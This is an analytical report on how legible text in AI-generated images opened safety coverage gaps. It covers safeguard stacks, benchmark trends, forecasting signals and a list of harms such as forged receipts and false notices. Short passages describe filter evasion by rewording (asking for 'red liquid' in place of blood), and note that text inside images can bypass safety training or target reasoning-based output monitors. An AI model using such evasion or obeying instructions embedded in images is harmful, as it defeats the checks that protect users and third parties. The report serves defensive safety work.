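# Safety gaps opened by new AI capabilities: the case of readable text in generated images

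## What a coverage gap is and how image generators are guarded

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written request into a picture. They reached a wide public in 2022, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened a beta version of its DALL·E 2 model. Anyone who asked DALL·E 2 for a printed notice, such as a water company's warning to boil tap water, could expect a plausible sheet of paper covered in letter-like shapes that spelled nothing. The model could fail even when asked for only two words. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh et al., 2022), the paper describing the model, includes its attempts at "A sign that says deep learning", and the lettering is incoherent.

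In 2026 the same request returns a usable page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists "dense text" among that model's improvements (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards). The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how OpenAI asked the next version test questions on biology and computer security, had it write its reasoning and answer inside an image, and graded the answer. This works only if the text is legible. OpenAI has since added a card for version 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* index.

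Text rendering is the ability to draw correctly spelled, readable words inside a picture. Shopkeepers and teachers had always wanted this from image generators, but forgers need it too. Developers had designed the filters of 2022 mainly for pictures of scenes, such as violence and nudity, rather than for pages of text. When a model gains an ability and its filters stay the same, there may be a coverage gap, meaning that some harmful outputs fall outside all of the filters.

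### From prompt to picture

*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) describes the image generators of 2022 as having two main parts. A text encoder converted the user's prompt into numbers, and a second network produced an image that fit those numbers. The encoders worked on whole words or chunks of words, so the second network received no direct information about spelling. Developers later overcame this weakness.

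The second network comes in two types. A diffusion model starts from random noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise in the image and subtracts a little of it until a clean picture remains. The encoder's numbers guide every step. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of the picture from the pieces before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used diffusion. 4o image generation, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025, is autoregressive and is part of the chat model itself.

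Words in a generated image are pixels, so software that checks text cannot examine them until another tool, usually optical character recognition (OCR), converts them to text. The words also may not appear in the user's request. With DALL·E 3, released in 2023, ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed prompts. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that can search the web and use the results in the image. If a user asks for a leaflet on some subject and leaves the wording to the system, a check on the user's prompt alone does not cover the text in the leaflet.

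### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can start guarding an image generator before they train it, by filtering the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company ran classifiers (small models that sort images into categories) over hundreds of millions of captioned images and deleted those that showed graphic violence or sexual content. The filters covered only those two categories and ignored the captions. OpenAI set them to delete too much rather than too little because it reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. They removed about 5 percent of the dataset, most of it harmless. The deletions also skewed the remaining data, making the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6 percent less frequent.

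A developer can also change the model itself. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) steer a picture away from unwanted content while it is forming, without an external classifier. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) retrained a text encoder so that offensive words lead to harmless words of similar form. Retraining doesn't check individual requests, but the protection stays with the model when it is copied. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because someone running a private copy can leave out a prompt check.

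Hosted services such as ChatGPT add further checks. The chat model makes the first one: it reads the conversation and can refuse to start the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers 4o image generation, describes this refusal as a first line of defence. With DALL·E 3, the chat model also rewrote requests, for instance by removing the names of public figures.

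The prompt filter comes next and checks the request and any pictures the user has uploaded. In 2023, OpenAI used text classifiers and blocklists of terms. For Images 2.5, a language model compares the request with the company's policies, and a separate monitor then checks all the text and images that reach the generator.

The output filter inspects the finished image before the user sees it. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI attached a small model to an existing image encoder to score images for sexual content alone. Since 4o image generation, the company has used a model trained to reason about its written content policies, alongside classifiers for child sexual abuse material. This change matters for readable text because a scoring model recognises what it learned from its training examples, whereas a reasoning monitor can in principle apply any written rule, including one about what the words in a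 picture mean, though someone has to write that rule first.

The remaining two safeguards act after the image is delivered. Provenance data records that an image came from an AI system but doesn't block anything. OpenAI attaches metadata in an industry format called C2PA and, with Images 2.5, adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across a user's conversations. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts where the misuse continues. All these safeguards together make up the safety stack.

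### What counts as a gap

A coverage gap is a kind of harmful output that a model can produce but that no existing safeguard was built to catch or has been shown to catch. Whether a gap exists depends on both the model and its whole safety stack, so a new capability can open one even if no filter changes. If only the prompt filter covers forged letters, protection is thin, but there is no gap. A filter built for another purpose can close a gap if someone tests it on the new kind of output and finds that it works. If the filter doesn't work, the gap remains, though the developer now knows about it.

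Offensive words inside pictures are the clearest published example. Kumar and colleagues prompted leading downloadable generators for images containing insults, slurs and sexually explicit terms, and every generator produced them. Earlier researchers had worked hard to stop these models from drawing violence or nudity, but a picture of a pleasant street with a slur on a shop sign contains neither. One older filter flagged some of the pictures, though fewer than half for any model. Kumar and colleagues attribute those detections to a side effect of the filter's image-matching model, which had not been trained to catch offensive text.

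The size of this gap depends on where the model runs. An ordinary toxicity checker flagged every offensive word in the main test set when applied to the prompts, so a hosted service with such a checker would catch the crudest cases. It would still miss phrases that are offensive only beside certain pictures. For example, "yellow fever" on a hospital wall refers to a disease, but next to people of a particular ethnicity it can be a sexual remark. A downloaded model has no such checker unless its user runs one.

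People confuse coverage gaps with ordinary filter errors, but the two need different repairs. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early classifier for sexual imagery caught only 1.6 percent of 64 hard images, many of them offensive only in one small area. The figure rose to 78 percent after OpenAI retrained the classifier on images with offensive patches pasted into them and checked three sections of each image instead of one. The first result was a filter error rather than a coverage gap, because OpenAI had built the classifier to find sexual imagery.

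A single filter can have both errors and coverage gaps. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) examined the filter shipped with Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight generator. The filter made errors in both directions, letting some sexual images through and blacking out harmless pictures made for the term "System Clock". It also ignored violence and gore, as earlier research had found, which is a gap when no other safeguard covers them. Developers may be able to fix an error with more examples or a different threshold, but someone must recognize the missing category before they can close a gap. Gaps are also harder to see in test results, because a developer who tests only images from the categories already on the list will measure the errors but miss the gap.

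The line between a coverage gap and an error is not always sharp. One could treat a small obscene patch in an innocent picture as a separate kind of output, in which case the early DALL·E 3 classifier had a coverage gap. A workable rule is to call a fault an error if better detection under the existing policy would fix it.

Evasion differs from a coverage gap because the user has to disguise a request that the filter would otherwise stop. Testers of DALL·E 3 found that they could ask for "red liquid" where a filter would have caught a request for blood. They also found that asking for the grainy style of a security camera produced misleading images that the system otherwise refused to draw or drew unconvincingly. A coverage gap lets the plain request through, so a developer can first test for one by asking for the harmful thing in ordinary words before trying any tricks. A developer who skips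 this test may mistake a gap for a jailbreak and spend months hardening a filter against disguises that users don't need.

Finally, a developer may have foreseen a harm and decided to allow it. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. With 4o image generation, it began allowing pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other content rules, and let them opt out. It also allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings, and acknowledged that users might bully someone with pictures that only the victim would recognise as hurtful. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create, and that blanket refusals prevent valuable uses, which are easy to overlook because they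 never happen.

Even someone who disagrees with that judgement can see that it was a deliberate choice. Outsiders have to rely on documents to tell a choice from a gap. A policy that names the harm and is dated no later than the release is good evidence of a choice. An explanation that appears only after the first complaints is consistent with either.

### Protection by inability

In 2022, image generators did not need a filter for forged letters, because DALL·E 2 and its rivals could not produce one. Liu and colleagues noted that the developers of Stable Diffusion listed "cannot render legible text" as a known limitation of their latest release. In one respect this inability was more effective than any filter, since no rewording of the request could get around it.

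Image generators' inability to spell was also a protection that nobody had designed. A filter has an owner, a threshold and usually a repeatable test, but this protection had none of these. Users and developers regarded it as a defect to fix. Nobody could fix it only for harmless uses, because a model that learns to letter a birthday card has learned most of what it needs to forge an eviction notice.

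Training-data filtering also works by making a model unable to do something, but developers do this deliberately and check the result. OpenAI trained two copies of an older generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and confirmed that the filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content. No one did a comparable check for spelling, because no one had counted bad spelling as a safeguard.

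By October 2023, weak text rendering offered less protection. DALL·E 3 handled text better than its predecessor, so OpenAI's testers tried to make official documents with it. They judged that its ability to produce convincing ones was limited and that other software remained more effective. Refusals gave some further protection, since the released system refused one of the testers' prompts, which asked for a Missouri birth certificate. The testers found minimal risk from diagrams and visual instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because the images were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and an attacker would also need materials and equipment.

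Of those reasons, the inaccuracy was specific to one model at the time, and within three years it no longer held. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 for its April 2026 card, it prompted the model for infographics and similar images that might help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess them. The expert found a limited number of the images accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then wrote a new version of its biological-risk policy specifically for images and had its monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

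## Seeing the capability before it arrives

The developers of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion acknowledged in 2022 that their models spelled poorly. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the academic group behind the first Stable Diffusion, lists this limitation along with imperfect photorealism and badly drawn faces. It also lists misuses, including impersonation and disinformation, taken from the card of another generator, DALL·E Mini. Neither list refers to the other. A reader who considered them together could have asked what people would do with these models once the limitation was gone. Research from the same year gave good reason to ask this.

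### What researchers knew by the end of 2022

Google described an image generator called Parti in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, June 2022). It trained four versions on the same data, with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each version drew 16 pictures per prompt, and a separate model selected the one that best matched the prompt. When the prompt called for a kangaroo with a sign saying "Welcome Friends!", or a green sign saying "Very Deep Learning" at the edge of the Grand Canyon, the 20-billion version wrote the text on the sign accurately and the 3-billion version did not.

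The usual measure of image quality barely reflected the arrival of readable text. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower number is better. As Parti grew, its FID fell from 14.10 to 10.71, then to 8.10 and 7.23. The last increase in size was the largest and brought readable signs, but it improved FID the least.

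Yu and colleagues judged the lettering from example pictures and did not count how often each version spelled correctly. They also asked people to compare the two largest versions on about 1,600 prompts. The raters thought the 20-billion-parameter version matched the prompt better in 62.7 percent of cases, and its advantage was especially clear on prompts involving writing or symbols. One of these prompts asked for a porcupine handing a peacock a check for $10,000. Google did not release Parti, so outsiders could not test how convincing its images of checks were.

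Six months later Liu and colleagues, also at Google, measured how much of the misspelling was due to the text encoder. They called the usual encoders character-blind because these had no access to individual letters. Character-aware encoders process text byte by byte, which in English means letter by letter.

The first test, WikiSpell, used only text. A model received a word from Wiktionary and had to write out its letters one at a time. T5-XXL, the character-blind model whose encoder Google used in its Imagen generator, spelled only 66 percent of the most common English words correctly. A character-aware model with a small fraction of its parameters got 97 percent right. Familiarity with a word gave T5-XXL almost no advantage, because a common word usually reaches the model as a single code number, which hides its spelling. Character-blind models could learn to spell if they were big enough.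 PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled at least 99 percent of English words correctly, but an encoder of that size was impractical for an image generator.

In a second test, called DrawText, small image generators that Liu and colleagues had trained with different encoders were each asked for a sign bearing a single word. The test used 500 words and four pictures per word. OCR software read the signs, and a picture counted as correct only if the whole word was right. The best accuracy was 94 percent on common words and 83 percent on rare ones, against 75 and 47 percent for what appears to be a version of Imagen that had trained 6.6 times longer. Compared with generators that differed only in the encoder, the gain was more than 25 points on common words and more than 30 on rare ones.

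The improvement also required only a slightly larger encoder. A generator with only a character-aware encoder followed the rest of the prompt less well, and raters preferred the character-blind design on 60 percent of prompts. Liu and colleagues then added a small character-aware encoder to the character-blind one. This made the encoder 4.8 percent larger, and the resulting generator spelled far better than the character-blind version and followed prompts about equally well.

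Every model Liu and colleagues trained still failed on longer passages. Even the best ones sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, and the team concluded that fixing this would require changes to the network that draws the picture. In their ethics statement, they warned that the work could help people make "fake signs and other misleading images containing visual text". They proposed digital signatures and better public education about misinformation.

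By December 2022, an attentive reader knew that a larger model or a better encoder could produce readable text, and that the better encoder required very few extra resources. The reader also had a warning about misuse from people who had just improved the technology, but nobody had published a date for when the capability would arrive.

### From signs to pages

Image generators could render short text before they could render long text. In April 2023, DeepFloyd, a research group at Stability AI, released IF, an open generator that could letter simple signs. DALL·E 3 followed that autumn, and Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 followed in 2024. By then, generators often rendered a shop name or a slogan correctly, but not a full page. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) shows images from DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1 with missing or corrupted characters in scenes that need long text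 or several separate pieces of text.

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added its new image generator to ChatGPT. Its announcement, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), presents accurate text as one of the main attractions. The safety section names child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes, nudity and graphic violence. It does not mention forged documents, though it refers readers to the system card for more detail. Futurism reported that the generator still had trouble at launch with very small lettering and non-Latin scripts such as Korean.

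Developers got access to the same technology in April 2025 as GPT Image 1, and GPT Image 1.5 followed in December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Google began its Nano Banana series in the second half of 2025 and announced Nano Banana 2 early in 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which developers know as GPT Image 2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised complex charts, scientific diagrams and text in several languages. By September, when version 2.5 came out, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

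*UltraText Bench* (2026) allows a comparison across these generations. Its 432 prompts cover 24 kinds of scene, including receipts, invoices, letters, forms and certificates, and each prompt specifies the exact text the image should contain. An AI judge scores each image from 0 to 100, mostly on whether the text is correct, complete and legible, so the scores are not percentages of correct characters. The table gives average scores for prompts of three typical lengths.

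| Generator | English, about 490 characters | English, about 2,390 characters | Chinese, about 740 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 18.5 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| FLUX.1 dev (2024) | 24.9 | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT Image 1 (April 2025) | 75.8 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (December 2025) | 97.3 | 77.2 | 18.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 (early 2026) | 98.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| GPT Image 2 (April 2026) | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.6 |

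The best open-weight model in the comparison, Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, scored 57.7 on the longest English prompts, which placed it between OpenAI's two 2025 models. On the longest Chinese prompts it scored 83.2, far above both.

A page that scores 99 can still contain errors, since the judge gave full marks to at least one picture with damaged small characters. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure that deducts points for every missing, wrong or superfluous piece of text. GPT Image 2 scored 98 out of 100 for well-formed letters but only 71 for reproducing the complete text. Its mistakes rarely affected important details, however. When *TextCanvasBench* tracked 192 essential facts, such as prices and units, through a set of pictures, GPT Image 2 kept 189 of them and Google's Nano Banana Pro kept 191.

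### Why usable documents arrive suddenly

Suppose a generator draws each character correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. A text of *n* characters then comes out perfect with probability *p*ⁿ. For a 200-character receipt, that probability is about 13 percent when *p* is 0.99 and about 82 percent when *p* is 0.999.

| Accuracy per character | 10-character sign perfect | 200-character receipt perfect | 1,000-character letter perfect |
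|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.99 | 90% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

When accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, someone who tests only short signs sees a good model get slightly better. But the same rise takes receipts from usually containing errors to usually being perfect, and makes error-free letters possible when they were almost impossible before.

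If a model renders each of a text's *n* characters correctly with probability *p*, the expected number of mistakes is *n*(1 − *p*). When mistakes are rare, the chance of a perfect text is close to *e* raised to minus that number. That chance therefore rises most steeply when the error rate is around one in *n*, which is half a percent for a 200-character receipt and a tenth of a percent for a 1,000-character letter. A model becomes useful to a forger before it reaches that error rate, because the forger can discard failed attempts. At a success rate of 13 percent, a perfect receipt takes seven or eight tries on average.

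Researchers have argued over the same pattern in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the progress looks smooth when answers can earn partial credit.

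Image generators offer some support for Schaeffer's side. LongText-Bench gives credit for partly correct text, and its English prompts mostly ask for a few dozen words. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports a score of 0.956 for GPT Image 1 on those prompts. GPT Image 2 scored between 0.964 and 0.981, depending on who ran the test. The two models look nearly equal there, but on the longest English prompts of UltraText Bench, GPT Image 1 scored 37.9 and GPT Image 2 scored 99.4. The tests differ in more than length, so this is not a clean experiment, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

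The scoring rule affects the measured improvement even when the pictures are the same. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests text and eight other skills with very hard prompts, and reports both a strict and a relaxed score. When a language model rewrote the prompts before they reached GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score more than doubled, from 14.9 to 33.0, while the relaxed score rose by about two thirds, from 29.6 to 48.9.

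Futurism reported that Gabriel Goh, who led the research on 4o image generation, called the model "a step change above previous models" and attributed its text to "many months of small improvements". Both can be true if the small improvements lowered the error rate enough for the model to render whole paragraphs correctly.

Scoring does not explain every sudden gain, though. Without letter counts for Parti's four sizes, we can't tell whether the largest model improved suddenly or continued a steady improvement. When Liu and colleagues changed only the encoder, accuracy on single words rose by more than 25 points. This jump was real, and extrapolating from earlier models would not have predicted it because it came from a design change.

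The assumption of independent mistakes is also too simple. Liu and colleagues found that their character-blind generators misspelled at least 10 percent of common words on every one of four attempts, so retrying would not have helped much. Generators with purely character-aware encoders spelled every common word correctly at least once. Retrying therefore became more effective at the same time as average accuracy improved. Long pages cause the opposite problem. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues kept four facts fixed in each scene and increased the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters. The facts' survival rate fell by 22.9 percentage points for an open-weight Boogu model and by 12.6 for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, though it barely changed for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. For weaker models, *p* itself falls as the page fills up, so the formula is too optimistic.

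A developer who wants to foresee harm needs both kinds of score. Partial-credit scoring shows the trend early enough to act on it. Whole-document scoring tracks the harm more closely, since a single wrong character can spoil a price or a phone number, but it is still a rough guide because a forgery with a misprint can fool a hurried reader.

### Signals a developer can watch

A model's listed limitations are the easiest signal to use because the developer writes the list. Customers want most of the missing abilities and engineers are usually working on them, so the list is also a rough forecast. Stable Diffusion's list pointed to readable text, better faces and more realistic photographs. The signal worked again in 2025, when the first reviews of 4o image generation mentioned its trouble with non-Latin scripts. OpenAI's scores on the longest Chinese prompts then rose from 9 to 18 to 99 over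 three releases. A team that had tested its filters only in English had about a year's notice of this improvement.

But such lists don't show when a limitation will be overcome. The entry on illegible text would have justified an alarm in 2022, more than two years before ordinary users could make a convincing page, and a team that raises alarms that early may be ignored by the time the capability arrives. An entry can also be dropped without notice in the next release, so somebody has to compare the old list with the new one. Product announcements help because they advertise what has just become possible. In its post on Images 2.5, OpenAI writes little about spelling but promises that developers can replace one element of a picture, such as "a piece of copy", and leave the rest alone. This is useful for making advertisements, but also for altering genuine documents.

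Comparing results across model sizes would have given the earliest technical warning. From Parti's pictures of signs in June 2022, an observer could have predicted that readable signs would spread as other companies built larger models. Its FID scores alone would not have supported that prediction, so a test meant to give early warning has to measure the ability in question.

A model's small size can also falsely reassure developers. The generator in *Planning and Rendering in Concert* got 82.9 percent of words right on a test with several pieces of text per picture. Qwen-Image, a much larger open-weight model with 20 billion parameters and more training data, scored only slightly higher, at 83.0 percent. A developer who had decided to worry about readable text only in models as large as Parti would have missed the smaller model.

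A product may get better at producing readable text even if its image model does not improve. In *GenOlympiad* the gain came entirely from better prompts. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a system that can write the code for a web page and have a browser draw it, so that the letters come from an ordinary font instead of the image generator. It can also inspect the result and repair it. Tests of the generator alone would miss these improvements, which is a reason to test the product that users will get.

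A small, published fix is better evidence about timing than the other signals are. Once Liu and colleagues had shown that a 4.8 percent larger encoder greatly improved spelling, any company training a new generator could try it. In December 2022, it was reasonable to forecast that short text would become reliable within one or two product generations. DALL·E 3 made good progress toward that ten months later.

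The same evidence could have misled a forecaster about longer text. Liu and colleagues had said that their fix left other errors in place, and their models failed on long passages. A forecaster who concluded from 94 percent accuracy on single words that forged letters were imminent would have been early by more than two years. The eventual solution was also different. OpenAI built 4o image generation into a chat model and credited training on the relationship between online images and text, followed by extensive further training. The published fix mattered because it showed that the problem could be solved, but watching for companies to adopt that particular encoder would have been a poor way to follow progress.

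Of these signals, only warnings in capability papers name a harm. They deserve more weight when they concern the ability the researchers have just improved. Stable Diffusion's borrowed list of misuses could have accompanied almost any image generator, whereas Liu and colleagues linked fake signs to better spelling. Still, a team that followed their statement exactly would have prepared for signs and general misinformation, and might not have thought of receipts or laboratory instructions. It would have worked on education and digital signatures, neither of which stops anyone from making a harmful image.

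A developer can better estimate when the capability will arrive by counting wrong characters at regular points during training. The error rate to watch for depends on the length of the documents that cause concern. It is about 0.5% for a short receipt and 0.05% for a page of 2,000 characters. The developer has to count the same way every time, because published figures for the same model on the same test can differ by more than the gap between rival models. For Nano Banana Pro on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports 0.949 and *WeLM-Image* (2026) reports 0.854.

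## Listing the harms a new capability opens

A forecast of when readable text will arrive doesn't tell a developer what people will do with it. The developer also needs a list of harm surfaces, meaning the distinct ways in which the new output can hurt someone, and needs it early enough to build safeguards. Four questions produce most of such a list:

1. What can the output do now that it could not do before?
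2. Which rules written for another medium now apply to it?
3. Which earlier decisions relied on the model being bad at this?
4. Who relies on the genuine version of the output?

### Asking the questions about readable text

The filters of 2022 judged a picture by what it showed. A fake receipt shows nothing objectionable, but someone can use it to do harm. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional visual harm, the risk from what an image enables and not only from what it depicts. Before generators could produce readable text, their pictures could shock people or mislead them about a scene. With readable text, a picture can also deliver a message, pass as a record, give instructions, or feed words to software that reads images. To list the new harms, the developer writes down a harmful version of each of these uses.

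Rules for other media can add more harms to the list. A company that runs a chatbot already has rules about written text, so its staff can check whether an image could now contain the text each rule covers. OpenAI did this for at least one subject in March 2025, when it based its image generator's rules about illicit instructions on the rules for its other models.

Putting harmful text in an image can make it more effective, even though the user could have typed the same words. Zhu and colleagues had five people rate 100 pairs, each consisting of a harmful image and a text version of the same content, for how well they would serve their purpose. The images scored higher for every function studied, and the difference was largest for fabricated evidence and simulated app or website screens. For example, a picture of a receipt looks more like proof of payment than a typed sentence stating that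 someone has paid a bill.

Old risk assessments show where a developer has relied on a model's inability to produce something harmful. A reviewer can search them for findings that the output was unconvincing or inaccurate, because each identifies a harm that someone considered and then set aside. OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 contains two such findings, one on official documents and one on weapons diagrams. Both harms belong on the list for any later model that spells better.

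Asking about genuine versions brings in people who never use the product. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers seven fields where people act on documents and photographs: finance, medicine, news and public safety, law, identity checks, civic debate and corporate security. An accounts department, for example, loses money if it accepts a picture of a payment confirmation without checking the transaction record. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the text is good enough to pass the first review where the image would be used. By that standard, a fake receipt becomes dangerous well before a fake passport does, because a busy expenses clerk looks less closely than a border officer.

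*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts believable fakes by format, such as notices, chat windows and exam papers, and also by how the image seems to have reached the viewer. A fake can look like a scan, a fax or a photograph of a screen, which suggests that a real original exists. The list of harms should therefore include fake notices that look crumpled and photographed, as well as clean ones.

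### Seven harm surfaces

For text rendering, the questions lead to the following list.

| Harm surface | Example | Who it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive words | A slur on a shop sign in a pleasant street | The people it insults |
| Words and picture that are hateful only together | A pest-control slogan above a photograph of worshippers | The group in the photograph |
| Forged records | A receipt for a meal that nobody ate | The employer who refunds it |
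| False notices and headlines | A university notice postponing an exam | Students who stay at home |
| Dangerous instructions | A labelled diagram for building a weapon | The weapon's victims |
| Counterfeit branding | A delivery card with a real courier's logo and a false phone number | The courier and its customers |
| Text aimed at software | An invoice with a false total, sent to an automated payment system | The company that runs the system |

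Words and pictures that are hateful only in combination need their own entry, because a good text filter and a good image filter can both miss them. For example, an ordinary slogan and a picture of people praying can each pass their filter even when the slogan is hateful in that picture. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2024) showed that image generators able to render text can produce such combinations. A blocklist helps little because a thousand harmless phrases and a thousand harmless scenes make a million pairs.

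Zhu and colleagues point to an earlier test of this problem, the Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020, which includes harmless variants so that a detector cannot succeed by using only the words or only the picture. A developer can do the same when writing examples for the list, by placing the pest-control slogan once above the worshippers and once above a rat trap, and pairing the photograph of the worshippers with a holiday greeting. A filter that blocks all three has learned to avoid the slogan or the people, and will refuse many legitimate requests.

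Text aimed at software is easy to overlook because no person needs to believe it. For example, an image can contain false data that an automated system accepts. Yang and colleagues asked 15 AI models that can read images to pick out 600 fakes made with GPT Image 2. With false alarms limited to 5 percent of real images, the models caught 10.5 percent of the fakes on average. A company that uses such a model to screen invoices would have little protection against fake ones.

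In the other version, the words in the image are instructions to an AI model. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which text inside a picture bypassed safety training that worked on typed requests. An output filter built on a reasoning model also reads images, so the developer should count it as a possible target.

The categories overlap. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had recently circulated online. The model illustrated all 30 on the first attempt, and several of the images were fake television news reports carrying real broadcasters' names. Such an image is both a false headline and counterfeit branding. The overlap is harmless if someone is responsible for testing each entry, but two teams may each assume that the other is covering the case.

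### What the developers wrote down

OpenAI listed some of these harms itself in its March 2025 system card for 4o image generation. It presented reliable text as an advance, but also named three capabilities that bring new risks: transforming uploaded images, photorealism, and following detailed instructions. It included rendered text and instructional diagrams in the last of these, and warned that without safeguards the model could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons.

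The card's discussion of specific risks is narrower, covering child safety, artists' styles, public figures, bias, erotic content, violent or hateful imagery, and instructions for illicit activities. Dangerous instructions clearly fall under the last of these, and offensive words could fall under the rules on hateful imagery. The discussion has no heading for forged documents, fraud or false notices, even though OpenAI's testers had tried to make official documents with DALL·E 3 about a year and a half earlier.

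Even the harm OpenAI did list, illicit instructions, received little manual testing. The card's human red-teaming results include 1,266 examples on violent, abusive or hateful imagery and 364 on erotic content, but only 25 on illicit instructions. OpenAI also generated thousands of automated test conversations from its written policies, including 309 on illicit instructions. Such tests can check a written rule more thoroughly than people can, but they can't reveal that a rule is missing.

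A public card is only a summary, and OpenAI may have had internal rules on forgery. But the card gives outsiders no evidence that anyone tested those rules.

The later cards do not close this gap. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 presents dense text as a leading improvement, but its section on new safety challenges lists only greater realism and the more convincing deepfakes it could produce. OpenAI tested the model's infographics for biological risk but reported this separately. The card for Images 2.5 has nearly the same section on new challenges. It divides its results into nine policy areas, none named for forged documents. Fraud may fall under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", but the published figures don't separate it.

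OpenAI also reported in 2026 that it had moved from matching images against a taxonomy to judging the real harm an output could do. This should help with readable text, because an evaluator who considers how a generated receipt could be used can object to it even if it fits no category. But evaluators can judge only the images that someone thinks to generate, and OpenAI still drew its test prompts from the safety categories it already tracked.

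Google published less about new risks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, lists eight new capabilities, including text editing, chart editing and infographics, and recommends the model for posters with clear text. It has no list of new harms, only six general policies on child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and unsound medical advice. These could cover a poster with dangerous instructions or a false cancer cure, but none mentions forgery or false notices. The card refers readers to the underlying language model's card for further safety details.

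Three months later, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) added text in several languages to the recommended uses of Nano Banana 2 and kept the same six policies. It also repeated the earlier card's warning that the model was poor at small text, long paragraphs and full pages. But Nano Banana 2 did very well on UltraText Bench's full English pages, so a safety team that relied on that warning would have underestimated the model.

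Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* does point to a separate general use policy that bars "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities". But a rule for users doesn't stop a model from generating a deceptive image unless a filter enforces it. Nano Banana Pro refused none of Chomnalez and Rubinson's 30 requests.

### Borrowing a published taxonomy

A developer could take a list of harms from the research literature instead of writing one. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its list on the usage policies of DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Microsoft, Meta and Google. The list has six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These are divided into 14 subcategories, with 6,432 test prompts in total.

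None of the 14 is for rendered text. The subcategory for trademarked logos comes closest, covering part of counterfeit branding. Forgery could in principle go under "other" illegal activities, but the taxonomy mostly concerns what a picture depicts. Its example of theft and robbery is a picture of a masked man looting a jewellery shop, which shows a crime but doesn't help anyone commit one. A forged invoice helps someone steal, even though the image shows only a sheet of paper.

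Zhang and colleagues' selection method would also have tended to exclude prompts that ask for text. They ran candidate prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and removed those whose pictures lacked the intended risky elements. This is sensible for testing current models, since a prompt that never works reveals little about their defences. But generators from both families did very poorly on UltraText Bench's long texts, so a request for a forged letter could have failed this check because of bad spelling. A later developer who reused the prompts would then have no test for forged letters, although the newer model could write them.

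A taxonomy derived from company policies is also limited to harms that companies already know about.

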